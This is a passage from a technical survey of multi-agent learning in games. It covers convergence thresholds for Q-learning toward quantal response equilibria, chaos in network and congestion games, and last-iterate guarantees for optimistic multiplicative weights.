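At these rates play even converges to a single point, the conflict network's own QRE. The mismatch between 5.6 and 4.8 can raise the KL divergence from this QRE at a rate of at most 0.4U, where U is the sum of the squared differences between the players' probabilities and their QRE values. Exploration lowers the divergence at a rate of at least 4TU, so it falls to zero from every interior start when T is above 0.1. At T = 0.35, every player ends up choosing action 2 more than 99.9% of the time. All three choosing action 2 is also a strict Nash equilibrium, since each earns 10.3 and would earn 7.6 by switching.

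The runs may have used different payoffs from the published ones, or steps too large for the continuous equation to describe. Large steps can produce this kind of motion. For example, if players replace their scores completely in every round (α = 1) at T = 0.35, play can settle into a three-round cycle. In each round two players almost always choose action 2, and the third, a different player each time, almost always chooses action 1. At T = 2.5 the QRE is stable against small disturbances under the same rule. This fits the reported pattern, but the published description isn't enough to determine the cause. None of these experiments demonstrates chaos.

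### Ordinary Q-learning behaves differently

Besides using a different step size, the equation differs from an ordinary Q-learning program by assuming that players update the score of every action in every round. The program updates only the score of the action just played, so a rarely played action keeps an out-of-date score for a long time. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, show how much this matters for two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

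The players can seem to have learned stable cooperation, but this is a long temporary phase, not an equilibrium. The discount factor, which sets how much weight a player gives to future rewards, drops out of the equation for a game without changing states. In the ordinary algorithm, however, raising it can make the fixed point unstable and surround it with a stable cycle, even in a game as simple as the prisoner's dilemma.

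Either of two changes brings the algorithm closer to the equation. Players can divide the learning rate by the probability of the chosen action, so that the scores of rarely chosen actions change more when those actions are played. Alternatively, players can hold their strategies fixed while collecting a batch of results and then update all the scores. Goll and colleagues cite earlier work in which batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 rounds matched the equation well and smaller ones did not. The bounds above therefore describe these modified learners better than ordinary ones.

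### How to measure closeness

The theorem concerns the long run, so a test should discard the early part of each run. Under the equation, the influence of the starting point falls by a factor of 1,000 in about 7/α rounds, or 70 rounds at α = 0.1, so a million steps is ample by that standard. In ordinary Q-learning, however, Goll and colleagues found temporary cooperation, which shows that behaviour that looks settled can still change. Runs should also begin from many points, including some near pure strategies, because a game that is not zero-sum can have several long-run patterns.

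When payoffs are noisy, a test that estimates a Lyapunov exponent must apply the same noise to both neighbouring paths, or the noise will drive them apart. The exponent does not measure how far play is from an equilibrium, because shrinking a chaotic path to a hundredth of its size leaves the exponent unchanged. Play can therefore be chaotic within 1% of an equilibrium or across the whole strategy space.

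Distance from equilibrium has to be measured separately. One measure is the largest distance after the early part of the run, which can be compared directly with the theorem's bound. Another is the share of time that play spends within a given distance. A high share is weaker evidence, because play may keep leaving, as it does under Foster and Young's hypothesis testing. When the equilibria are known, the distance can be calculated exactly, as *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers* (2025) does for learners who send jobs to servers. In its 200 simulations at each run length, play settled near a Nash equilibrium. The distance of average play from equilibrium shrank roughly as one over the square root of the run length, so average play was about ten times closer in a run 100 times as long.

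In larger games nobody knows the equilibria, so researchers usually measure exploitability, the average amount that players could gain by deviating. When the 60% matcher faces a 50/50 opponent, exploitability is 0.1, because the matcher could gain 0 and the opponent 0.2. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an exploitability of ε guarantees only that no player in an n-player game can gain more than nε. Exploitability should also be computed from the strategies players use in each round, not from their average over time.

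### Deep reinforcement learners

Programs that choose actions with neural networks match the equation less closely, because training adds its own noise. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the tests for chaos to such learners. They train deep Q-learners that don't model one another, discard the early steps, and repeat each experiment with eight random seeds. They estimate the Lyapunov exponent, the spread of the learners' parameters, and the dimension of the set the path fills. A dimension near 0 indicates a fixed point, and one near 1 indicates a loop. They also plot when the path returns to earlier states.

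The exponent was 0.039 and the dimension 1.15 in matching pennies, compared with about zero and 0.44 in the prisoner's dilemma. Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret the matching pennies result as cycling, although a positive exponent on its own would suggest chaos. Noise in training can also push nearby states apart, so an exponent as small as 0.039 is weak evidence of chaos.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues measure spread around the learners' own average rather than around an equilibrium, and the two can be far apart. When they removed all random exploration at the end of training, learning in matching pennies converged to a fixed point. But players who always choose the action with the highest score play pure strategies. At any pair of pure strategies in this game, the loser could gain 2 by switching, which is as far from equilibrium as play can be.

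Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, measure distance from equilibrium instead. They wrote programs that calculate this distance, called exploitability, exactly in five two-player zero-sum games, such as a version of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. The games have between 6 million and 27 million distinct situations in which a player may have to choose, and each calculation takes under two minutes. Across 7,000 training runs, they compared simple policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions, with methods built on game-theoretic algorithms such as fictitious play.

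The simple methods did at least as well as the others, and usually better, even though plain policy-gradient learners often cycle or become chaotic when they train against themselves. The successful methods limit the size of each update and reward randomness in play, and this reward acts much like the exploration term in Q-learning. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier studies set this reward too low. They measured each run's final policy after ten million steps, and preliminary experiments suggested that exploitability was still falling then. Their results show how close the learners ended up to equilibrium, but not whether their strategies cycled along the way.

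In still larger games, exploitability can't be calculated exactly, so researchers freeze the learned policy and train a new opponent to beat it, as *NashPG* (2025) does with the policy-gradient method PPO. This test gives a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might win more. *Reinforcement Learning* applies the test to a two-player fighting game, where the trained opponent won more than half its games against the policies of every method. It concludes that none of the methods came close to equilibrium. However, winning more than half the games shows only that a policy is not an exact equilibrium, and judging how close it is also requires knowing the margin. Human players could also beat the policies fairly consistently with simple tactics such as defending and timing low kicks, which is further evidence of weakness.

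Stable training is not a reliable sign of closeness to equilibrium either. *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (2025) trained two large teams against each other in two games. In a version of rock–paper–scissors, the teams' exploitabilities were 0.002 and 0.004, compared with an equilibrium payoff of −0.331. In a battlefield game the training losses also settled, but one team's exploitability was 4.7 and the other's was 26.1, which is about a third of the equilibrium benchmark of 76.3. The paper suggests that this game may have no equilibrium.

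*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) scores games by how close they are to potential games, a well-behaved class. In simulations, the score predicted well whether regret-minimising learners converged. It was very low for auctions in which every bidder pays, and much higher for first-price and second-price auctions, where learning tends to succeed. It also fell as the number of players or actions grew. The 2023 experiments contain no comparable test of whether a game's distance from a zero-sum game predicts how far play ends up from the QRE. Such a test would need games at known distances from zero-sum games, including some chosen to be difficult, and a measured distance from the QRE for each.

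## Exploration, memory and network links as conditions for convergence, 2023 to 2025

The 2023 theorem for games close to zero-sum limits how far Q-learning can stray, but it does not establish whether play ever settles. With enough exploration, play settles in any game. The amount required matters because agents that explore heavily respond only weakly to payoffs.

### A threshold for every game

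Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, measure how strongly players affect one another by an influence bound, B. It is the largest change in the payoff of any one action when a single opponent switches action. They prove that in a game with N players, Q-learning converges to a unique QRE from every interior start if every player's exploration rate satisfies

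T > B (N − 1)

The proof uses monotone games. With r_k(x) again standing for the payoffs of player k's actions, a game is monotone if, for any two profiles x and y,

Σₖ (x_k − y_k) · [ r_k(x) − r_k(y) ] ≤ 0

In a monotone game, roughly, when players shift towards some actions, the payoffs of those actions do not on balance rise relative to the others. Formally, for any two strategy profiles x and y, the difference in strategies times the difference in payoffs, summed over all actions and players, is never positive. In a network zero-sum game this sum is exactly zero because the cross terms cancel. Exploration at rate T subtracts T times the KL divergences between x and y in both directions, so in a monotone game any positive T makes the sum negative whenever x and y differ, and play converges. This result also covers games with a concave potential, but not coordination games, which can have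 several quantal response equilibria (QREs) at low T.

In other games the sum can be positive, and exploration has to outweigh it. A short calculation shows how much is enough. Let G be the most that one opponent's switch can change the payoff gap between two of a player's actions, which is at most 2B. If x_k and y_k differ by a share v_k of the probability, the sum is at most G(N − 1) Σ v_k². Exploration subtracts at least 4T Σ v_k², by the estimate that tightened the 2023 bound. Learning therefore converges if

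T > G (N − 1)/4

This threshold is at most half the published one, and sometimes far less. In Kianercy and Galstyan's prisoner's dilemma, B is 3 but G is 1, because most of the opponent's effect on the player's payoff is the same whichever action the player chooses, so the threshold drops from 3 to 0.25.

No guarantee that covers all games can use a lower threshold than this formula gives. Suppose each of N players picks one of two actions and earns 1 for every other player who picks the same one. G is 2, so the formula gives (N − 1)/2. Below that value, the 50/50 QRE becomes unstable and two others appear, in which most players pick the same action. A threshold that works for every game must therefore grow in proportion to the number of players.

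Individual games can converge with much less exploration. In Jordan's game, where three players form a circle, the published threshold is 2 and the formula gives 1, but the exact threshold is 0.25 because the players' influences partly cancel around the circle. The gap is larger in the conflict network from the 2023 experiments, where the formula gives 2.8 but learning converges at any T above 0.1.

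### Typical games on a network

Both this guarantee and Sanders and colleagues' finding that chaos becomes more common as players are added assume that every player affects every other. In *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, Hussain and Belardinelli (2023) instead gave each player a fixed number of neighbours, N₀. To study how a typical game behaves, they drew the payoffs at random with mean 0 and variance 1. As in Galla and Farmer's games, Γ is the correlation between two players' payoffs, in this case the two players on each link. It ranges from −1 (zero-sum) to 0 (uncorrelated).

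In the limit of infinitely many actions, one averaged equation describes learning in all games with the same Γ. Hussain and Belardinelli disturb its fixed point slightly and find that the disturbance cannot die out if

1/N₀ < ⟨ 1/(T/x − N₀Γχ)² ⟩

Here x is an action's probability at the fixed point, scaled so that every action has x = 1 under uniform play. The brackets denote an average over actions, and χ measures the total response of play to a small change in payoffs. The total number of players does not appear in the formula.

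At Γ = 0 the steps that led to the threshold of Sanders and colleagues work here too. With n actions and ordinary probabilities, they put the boundary at

T = √(e N₀/n)

For 50 actions this is 0.33 on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, and 1.63 when 50 players are all linked to one another. A negative Γ enlarges the denominator in the general condition, so more competitive games converge at lower T. At Γ = −1 any positive T is enough, as Leonardos and colleagues had proved.

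To test this, Hussain and Belardinelli ran Q-learning for 75,000 steps in 50 random games for each choice of Γ and T. A run counted as settled if every probability varied by less than 1% over the last 10,000 steps and the average variance was below 0.00001. The simulated boundary had the predicted shape. As players were added, it stayed constant in a ring and rose in a fully connected network. It lay at somewhat higher T than predicted, which they attributed to runs that were still converging when the simulations ended.

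### Guarantees that count neighbours

A typical game is not the worst one, and a designer may want certainty. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* gives three conditions, any one of which guarantees convergence to a unique QRE in a network game:

- T_k > B_k d_k for every player k, where B_k is the player's own influence bound and d_k the number of neighbours
- T > ½ σ d_max, where d_max is the largest number of neighbours anyone has
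- T > ½ σ ρ, if every link has the same pair of payoff tables

σ measures how far the players' interests coincide. Adding the two players' payoffs in every cell gives a matrix for each link, and σ is the largest factor by which any of these matrices can lengthen a vector. It is zero if every link is zero-sum. ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. It lies between the average and the largest number of neighbours. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023) had presented the condition with d_max in a workshop paper, *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*.

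In a network version of Shapley's game, σ is 2. With 15 players the thresholds are:

| Network | d_max | ρ | T from d_max | T from ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Star (one hub linked to everyone) | 14 | 3.7 | 14 | 3.7 |
| Fully connected | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The ring's threshold does not change as players are added, and the star's threshold, calculated from ρ, grows only as the square root of the number of players. In simulations, the boundary stayed flat for the ring, grew linearly for the full network and fell in between for the star.

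The numbers themselves are loose. Under the Q-learning equation, the even mix in the ring is already stable against small disturbances at T = ⅓. Part of the excess comes from σ. A change of strategy adds as much probability to some actions as it removes from others, but the vector that gives σ = 2 has equal entries, which no change of strategy can produce. Considering only vectors that sum to zero reduces σ to at most 1 in this game. On such vectors the pull of exploration is also twice as strong as the published proof assumes. The two corrections give

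T > ¼ σ₀ ρ

where σ₀ is the reduced value. The ring's threshold falls from 2 to 0.5 and the full network's from 14 to 3.5. This argument bounds each link separately, so the links may have different payoff tables.

The guaranteed thresholds are still far above typical ones. In a random table with 50 actions, the largest difference between two entries in a row is usually about 6, so the condition with B_k requires T above about 12 on a ring. Learning in a typical game of that kind settles at a T of about 0.33.

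### Random networks

Designers of robot swarms or sensor networks often control how dense the links are, but not which links exist. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, therefore study networks drawn at random. In an Erdős–Rényi network, each pair of the N players is linked with probability p, independently of the rest. They prove that, except with a small probability f, the largest eigenvalue satisfies

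ρ ≤ (N − 1)p + √( 2(N − 1)p(1 − p)L ) + ⅔L, where L = ln(2N/f)

The term (N − 1)p is the expected number of neighbours, and the rest allows for random networks in which an agent has more neighbours than expected. Q-learning converges if T exceeds σ times this bound. The theorem as printed omits σ, but the lemma used to prove it includes σ. The lemma's condition is also twice as strict as the 2024 condition, and the calculation above suggests that this extra factor of two is unnecessary.

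For 150 players with p = 0.05 and f = 5%, the bound on ρ is 7.5 + 11.1 + 5.8 = 24.4. In the version of rock–paper–scissors with tie payoffs of 0.5 and −0.3, σ is 0.2, so the threshold is 4.9. Leonte and colleagues simulated 50 runs at each setting and took the boundary to be the lowest T at which all of them converged. For networks this sparse, the boundary stayed below 2 even with more than 150 players. A typical network of this size has ρ of about 8.4, which would put the threshold at 1.7, so most of the gap between 4.9 and the simulated boundary comes from the allowance for an unlucky draw of the network.

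If the number of players rises from 150 to 15,000 and p falls to keep the expected number of neighbours the same, the guaranteed threshold rises only from 4.9 to 6.1. If p stays at 0.05, the threshold rises to about 179.

The stochastic block model adds communities. Players in the same community c are linked with probability p_c and players in different ones with probability q. For C communities of equal size, the bound is

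ρ ≤ m + √(2sL) + ⅔L

m = (N − N/C)q + (N/C − 1)p_max

s = (N − N/C)q(1 − q) + (N/C − 1)·max p_c(1 − p_c)

Here m is the expected number of neighbours in the best-connected community. Under the threshold, every player must explore as much as that community needs. In 1,024 simulated runs with 200 players in five communities, strategies varied less in the sparser communities than in the denser ones over the last 300 steps. Leonte and colleagues suggest that players in sparser communities could explore less than the theorem requires, but they don't prove it. The same dependence on density appeared in conflict networks, where each link has its own payoffs.

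### What a fixed step changes

These simulations run the step-by-step algorithm with a learning rate of α = 0.1, while the theorems concern the continuous equation. In the rock–paper–scissors networks, the step size probably determines the boundary between convergence and non-convergence. For the typical 150-player network, the even mix is stable against small disturbances under the equation at any T above about 0.28. The algorithm's threshold is about 1.3, because players circle the equilibrium and each finite step carries them slightly outwards. With 25 players and p = 0.75, the thresholds are about 0.6 for the equation and 2.7 for the algorithm. This fits the simulations, where such dense networks could fail to converge with as few as 25 players. The algorithm's threshold falls roughly as the square root of α, but a smaller α also slows learning.

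A continuous rule can have more than one discrete version. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares a biological model of selection, a model of imitation between pairs of players, and MWU. All three approach the replicator dynamics as their steps shrink, but with fixed steps they can behave very differently, even in symmetric two-by-two games.

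Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2023), in *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics*, add forgetting to the two-route congestion game. With a memory-loss rate m between 0 and 1, the share x on route 1 follows

ln(x′/(1 − x′)) = (1 − m) ln(x/(1 − x)) − a(x − b)

At m = 0 this is the two-route map from before, and at m = 1 travellers remember only the last round. In the terms of Q-learning, m is the learning rate α and the exploration rate is mN/a, where N is the total traffic. The continuous equation converges here at any positive exploration rate because the game is monotone. With fixed steps and b = ½, the equal split is stable only if

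a < 4(2 − m)

That limit is 8 without memory loss and 4 with complete memory loss, so for a given a, forgetting makes the equilibrium easier to destabilise. But complete memory loss rules out chaos, because the more travellers take route 1 in one round, the fewer take it in the next. Two rounds of play therefore preserve the order of any two starting shares. Shares observed every second round move in one direction only, so play either settles or ends up alternating between two values.

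Partial memory loss doesn't always prevent chaos. At m = 0.1, a = 20 and b = 0.7, a share of 99.995% falls to 95.3%, then to 8.7%, and then rises to 99.996%. Two falls followed by a return to the starting share or above imply Li–Yorke chaos, by the usual test with the directions reversed. Setting m = 1 removes the chaos, but from almost every start the share then alternates between about 0.2% and nearly 100% instead of settling at the rest point of 66.6%. Memory loss also breaks the cancellation that fixed the average share at b, so this cycle averages about 50% instead of 70%.

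*Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, by Bielawski and co-authors, proves that a large population can behave chaotically even when its learners differ and their interests are strongly aligned, leaving every individual worse off. The time average of the population's average behaviour still converges.

The two-route game without memory loss shows how this can happen. If type j learns at rate a_j and X is the overall share on route 1, the log-odds of type j change by −a_j(X − b) each round. All types respond to the same signal, so the running total of X − b determines the whole population's state. Small disturbances die out if the average of a_j x_j(1 − x_j) over the population is below 2, where x_j is type j's share on route 1. If everyone mixes evenly and half the population learns at rate 4 and half at rate 20, the average is 3 and play is unstable, although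 the slow half would settle on its own. Differences in habits can help more than differences in speed. If half the population takes route 1 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the equal overall split stays stable for rates up to about 22, compared with 8 when everyone mixes evenly.

### Networks that allow cycles but not chaos

Some games rule out chaos at any level of exploration. *Non-chaotic limit sets in multi-agent learning* (Czechowski and Piliouras, 2023) studies connected games with any number of players and any payoffs, in which each player has two actions and at most one other player affects each player's payoffs. It proves that under the replicator dynamics and related rules, any path that stays away from pure strategies approaches a rest point, a loop, or a set of rest points joined by paths. These are also the only possibilities in two dimensions.

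The proof tracks each player's log-odds, which change at a rate that depends only on the one player who affects them, and the direction of that influence never reverses. John Mallet-Paret and Hal Smith showed in 1990 that a ring of such influences behaves like a two-dimensional system, however many variables it contains. A connected network in which each player is influenced by at most one other contains at most one ring. The remaining players lie downstream of the ring and inherit its behaviour.

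Without exploration, many paths approach pure strategies, a case the 1990 theorem does not cover. Q-learning avoids this problem in rings because exploration adds a term that keeps each player's log-odds bounded. The theorem permits this term because it depends only on the player's own log-odds. The behaviour of Jordan's game is therefore known on both sides of the exact threshold, T = 0.25. Above it, play converges to 50/50. Below it, play approaches a loop from every interior start except those in which all three players have the same probabilities.

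The conditions are close to necessary. Czechowski and Piliouras construct a six-player game of matching pennies in which two players each respond to two others. Play can combine two cycles whose periods have no common multiple, so it never repeats exactly, though it isn't chaotic. They also reproduce a three-player game by Telmo Peixe and Alexandre Rodrigues in which every player affects every other and the replicator dynamics are chaotic. In rock–paper–scissors, three actions per player are enough for chaos even with only two players.

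### What convergence costs

At the published threshold, T = B(N − 1), all the opponents together can change the log-odds between two of a player's actions by at most 2, enough to move the player from choosing an action 27% of the time to choosing it 73% of the time. The guarantee works by making players respond weakly, whether or not responding would increase their payoffs.

*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* sharpens the earlier (T ln n) bound by giving the exact loss. At a QRE, the most a player can gain by deviating is

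T × ( ln x_max − Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ )

where x_max is the player's largest probability. On a ring with two actions and link payoffs between 0 and 5, the condition with B_k can require T = 10. A player could then be giving up as much as 2.7, when the gap between the two actions can't exceed 10.

The outcome can also be poor even when the loss from deviating is zero. When ten players each earn 1 for every other player who picks the same action, 50/50 is the only QRE for any T above 4.5. This mix is an exact Nash equilibrium, but each player earns 4.5 per round on average instead of the 9 they would earn if all ten picked the same action.

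One remedy is to start with exploration rates above the threshold and then lower them. The 2024 paper proposes a central scheme that repeatedly lowers the rate of the player with the most to gain by deviating. The scheme stops when play no longer converges and keeps the last QRE it found. In 500 random games on a ring of 15 players, it generally reduced exploitability over 150,000 steps. The players still learn independently, but tuning their exploration rates requires a central observer who can see every player's strategy.

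Convergence may not be desirable in every game. Hussain and colleagues prove that the total payoff in a network game, averaged over time, is at least the equilibrium total if the players' summed regret per unit of time vanishes and their average strategies converge to the equilibrium. Vanishing regret means that the players together do at least as well as if each had always used their average strategy. Each payoff in a network game is a sum over pairs of players, so the payoff from always using that strategy depends only on the opponents' average strategies, which converge to the equilibrium.

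Hussain and colleagues caution that an individual player might still lose. But the argument also applies to each player separately, so if each player's regret vanishes, as it does under the replicator dynamics, no player's average payoff is lower than at equilibrium. The two-route game is consistent with this because regret there stays large when the step sizes are fixed.

Jordan's game falls outside the theorem, since play without exploration spirals towards pure strategies in ever longer runs and its average never settles. Czechowski and Piliouras cover it with a different argument. They consider two-action players arranged in a ring, where each player's payoffs depend on one neighbour, and a switch by that neighbour always makes one of the player's actions better and the other worse. Such a game has a Nash equilibrium that gives each player only the payoff they could guarantee alone, and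 players with vanishing regret can't average less than that. In Jordan's game the total payoff is 1.5 per round at equilibrium and close to 2 when play is near the edge of the strategy space. Exploration at any T above 0.25 makes play converge, but lowers the total by about half a point.

In simulations by Hussain and colleagues of 35 random games with five or seven players, total payoff fell on average as T rose, though not in every game. Some of that fall occurs because players choose worse actions more often, which continues after play has settled. Total payoff cannot fall this way in games where it is constant. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games* (2026) reports chaos in matching pennies among actor-critic learners, which separately estimate how good a situation is and what to do in it. Rewarding randomness in their play reduced the chaos and moved them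 towards an even split of the payoffs.

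## Learning rules built so that play itself approaches equilibrium, 2022 to 2026

Exploration can make Q-learning converge, but to a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) rather than a Nash equilibrium. Optimistic learning aims for an exact Nash equilibrium by changing how players use past payoffs. Its guarantees mostly cover zero-sum and related games, since no learning rule of the usual kind converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

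### Predicting the next payoff

In optimistic learning, each player acts as if the next round's payoffs will equal the last round's. Applied to MWU, the idea gives optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU):

new xᵢ = xᵢ exp(η(2rᵢ − rᵢ′)) / Σⱼ xⱼ exp(η(2rⱼ − rⱼ′))

Here r is the payoff from the latest round and r′ is the payoff from the round before. The player adds r twice, once as a result and once as a forecast of the next payoff, and subtracts r′, which was the previous forecast.

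In matching pennies with payoffs of ±1 and η = 0.4, the two rules produce different play within a few rounds. The table shows each player's probability of playing heads.

| Round | Plain MWU: matcher | Plain MWU: opponent | OMWU: matcher | OMWU: opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 46.0% | 60.0% | 46.0% |
| 2 | 58.5% | 42.1% | 56.9% | 42.1% |
| 3 | 55.3% | 38.8% | 52.2% | 40.6% |
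| 4 | 50.9% | 36.8% | 47.8% | 41.6% |
| 5 | 45.6% | 36.5% | 44.9% | 44.1% |
| 6 | 40.3% | 38.1% | 43.6% | 47.3% |

Heads and tails earn the matcher the same in round 0, but heads earns 0.16 less in round 1. The plain rule reacts only to this difference, while the optimistic rule also reacts to the change since round 0 and so moves the matcher's log-odds twice as far. Each player therefore reverses direction earlier under the optimistic rule. The matcher's probability of heads falls to 43.6% before rising again, compared with 32.0% under the plain rule.

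Close to 50/50, the distance from equilibrium in log-odds grows by 7.7% a round under the plain rule and shrinks by 10.6% under the optimistic one. At η = 0.1, the growth and the shrinkage are both about 0.5%. Above η ≈ 0.58, the optimistic rule is also unstable.

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, explain the damping by comparing the rules with learning in continuous time, where play stays on a closed loop. A plain step follows the direction of the loop in a straight line, so it ends slightly outside. A step that used the next round's payoffs would end slightly inside. Players cannot take that step because those payoffs depend on what the others will do, but the optimistic forecast lets them approximate it.

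### Some rounds, most rounds, every late round

Claims that play approaches equilibrium can differ in how many rounds they cover. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025) distinguish three guarantees for zero-sum games in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence...*. All three bound the duality gap, the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating.

- Best-iterate: the smallest gap in the first K rounds goes to zero as K grows.
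- Random-iterate: the average gap over the first K rounds goes to zero.
- Last-iterate: the gap in round K itself goes to zero.

A random-iterate guarantee covers most rounds. If the average gap is 0.01, at most one round in ten can have a gap above 0.1. A best-iterate guarantee may cover only one round, and play can leave the equilibrium right afterwards. Unlike time-average convergence, these guarantees concern strategies the players actually used.

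The speed of convergence may also depend on the game. A uniform rate is a single bound on that speed that holds for every game of a given size with payoffs in a given range. Without a uniform rate, a rule can converge in every game and still take arbitrarily long in some.

### A limit on how much players can move

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022), in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games*, obtain convergence from a bound on regret. For optimistic rules of a broad family, each player's total regret is at most

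a + b × (sum of squared changes in the player's payoffs) − c × (sum of squared changes in the player's strategy)

The constant a accounts for regret from the start of play. The middle term raises the regret bound when a player's forecasts are wrong, and the last term lowers it when the player changes strategy. A player's payoffs change only when the others change their strategies, so with a small enough learning rate, the reductions from the others' changes outweigh the increase from that player's wrong forecasts. For optimistic mirror descent, a family that includes OMWU and optimistic gradient steps, a rate of 1/(4(n − 1)) is small enough for n players.

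In a network zero-sum game, the players' regrets sum to at least zero, because each player's best fixed strategy does at least as well as that player's average strategy against the others' averages, and the payoffs of the average strategies sum to zero. The squared movements subtracted in the regret bounds must therefore total less than a constant, however long play lasts. By this path-length argument, in at least one of K rounds the players move by at most a constant divided by √K.

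Under gradient-type rules, a player whose strategy hardly changes has little to gain by deviating. Some round among the first K is therefore an approximate equilibrium with an error proportional to 1/√K (a best-iterate guarantee), so an error ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many rounds. Anagnostides and colleagues add that play also converges in the limit, but they give no rate. Under OMWU, a small change in strategy doesn't imply a small gain from deviating, because the rule multiplies every change by the current probability. A player close to a pure strategy barely moves even when another action would give a much higher payoff.

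The same credits say something about games where play doesn't converge. Let W be the players' total payoff and OPT the highest possible total. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, when every player switches alone to their part of one profile, the payoffs after those switches add up to at least λ times that profile's total minus μW. Applying this to the best profile and adding up over K rounds gives

(1 + μ) × average W ≥ λ × OPT − (total regret)/K

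In a (λ, μ)-smooth game, if regret vanishes, the average total payoff is at least λ/(1 + μ) of the optimum, a fraction called the robust price of anarchy. When optimistic learners stay away from every approximate equilibrium, their strategies keep changing, and the negative terms in their regret bounds keep growing. Total regret then becomes negative, and the average total payoff rises above this bound.

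Optimistic play therefore either comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium at some point or beats the benchmark by at least γ²/(16η(1 + μ)) per round, where γ is proportional to how far play stays from equilibrium. With γ = η = 0.1 and μ = 1, this margin is only 0.003, and the benchmark may be low. Fictitious play shows the same pattern in Shapley's game, where players earn more by cycling than they would at the equilibrium.

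Ordinary mirror descent has a similar guarantee in games at distance δ from a potential game. The potential rises whenever play is not an approximate equilibrium with an error of order √δ. The players may use different mirror descent algorithms, a case that Candogan and colleagues had left open.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that optimistic gradient steps can diverge in a game arbitrarily close to a zero-sum one when strategies are unbounded. Suppose each player picks two numbers, and the first player earns x₁y₁ + 0.01x₂y₂ while the second earns the negative of that amount. If the second player's small term changes sign, both players gain when x₂ and y₂ grow together, and these two numbers grow without limit.

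However, the growth is slow, with the numbers taking about 700 rounds to double at η = 0.1. If strategies had to stay between −1 and 1, no player could gain more than 0.02 from the second pair. The instability affects distance in strategies much more than payoffs. Hussain and colleagues' bound for Q-learning avoids the problem because exploration pulls play back.

### How memory keeps learners away from equilibrium

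Constantinos Daskalakis and Ioannis Panageas proved in 2019 that OMWU converges in the last iterate in zero-sum games with a single equilibrium. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, show that the wait can be arbitrarily long even with two actions each. In their game the row player pays the column player these amounts, where θ is a small positive number:

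| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ½ + θ | ½ |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

At θ = 0.01, the row player chooses row 1 about 99% of the time in equilibrium, and the column player chooses column 1 about 49.5% of the time. Suppose both start at 50/50 with η = 0.1. The figures below come from the continuous version of the rule, which is accurate enough here.

1. Column 2 pays more until the row player reaches 99%, so the column player's share on column 1 falls to about 7%. Row 1 is then much cheaper for the row player, who moves almost entirely to it.
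2. Column 1 is now the better column, but by at most 0.01 a round. The column player takes about 2,500 rounds to get back to 49.5%. In all those rounds row 1 is cheaper, and the row player's running total in its favour keeps growing.
3. Beyond 49.5%, row 2 is cheaper, but the row player needs about another 2,500 rounds to work off the total. Meanwhile the column player goes on to about 92%.

At that point the row player is losing about 0.51 a round and would lose 0.08 by switching to row 2. Halving θ roughly doubles the wait without shrinking the loss. Play converges in ever smaller loops in each of these games, but no bound that depends only on the game's size and the number of rounds can go to zero.

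Cai and colleagues attribute the delay to the learner's memory of past payoffs. Optimistic gradient steps update the probabilities directly, so once a probability reaches 0 or 1, further evidence in the same direction has no effect. Their last-iterate gap shrinks uniformly, at a rate of 1/√K. A close variant that uses the same measure of distance but keeps a running total of payoffs has the same delay as OMWU. Shrinking the learning rate probably doesn't help, since the learner then takes even longer to reverse the total, and simulations with an adaptive rate still cycled. Q-learning avoids this buildup because it gives old payoffs less and less weight.

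The three guarantees come apart for OMWU:

| Uniform guarantee | Optimistic gradient | OMWU |
|---|---|---|
| Best-iterate gap | 1/√K | About 1/√K in two-by-two games |
| Average gap | 1/√K | No faster than 1/ln K |
| Last-iterate gap | 1/√K | None |

The slow average comes from the game above, where the bad stretch lasts for a substantial share of all rounds so far. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-iterate rate for OMWU, which improves on an earlier K^(−1/6). This rate measures distance from equilibrium only in payoffs. In some games, the strategies stay far from the equilibrium throughout a long stretch, so OMWU has no uniform guarantee on distance between strategies, even for its best round.

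For a fixed game with a single equilibrium that uses every action, KL divergence provably falls exponentially. The time it takes to halve can grow exponentially in 1/p, where p is the smallest probability in the equilibrium, and a matching lower bound shows that better analysis can't remove this dependence.

### Playing the running average

In zero-sum games, the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium under any learning rule whose regret per round goes to zero. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) turns this into last-iterate convergence. Each player runs an ordinary learning rule privately and, in round t, plays the average of the strategies the rule has proposed so far.

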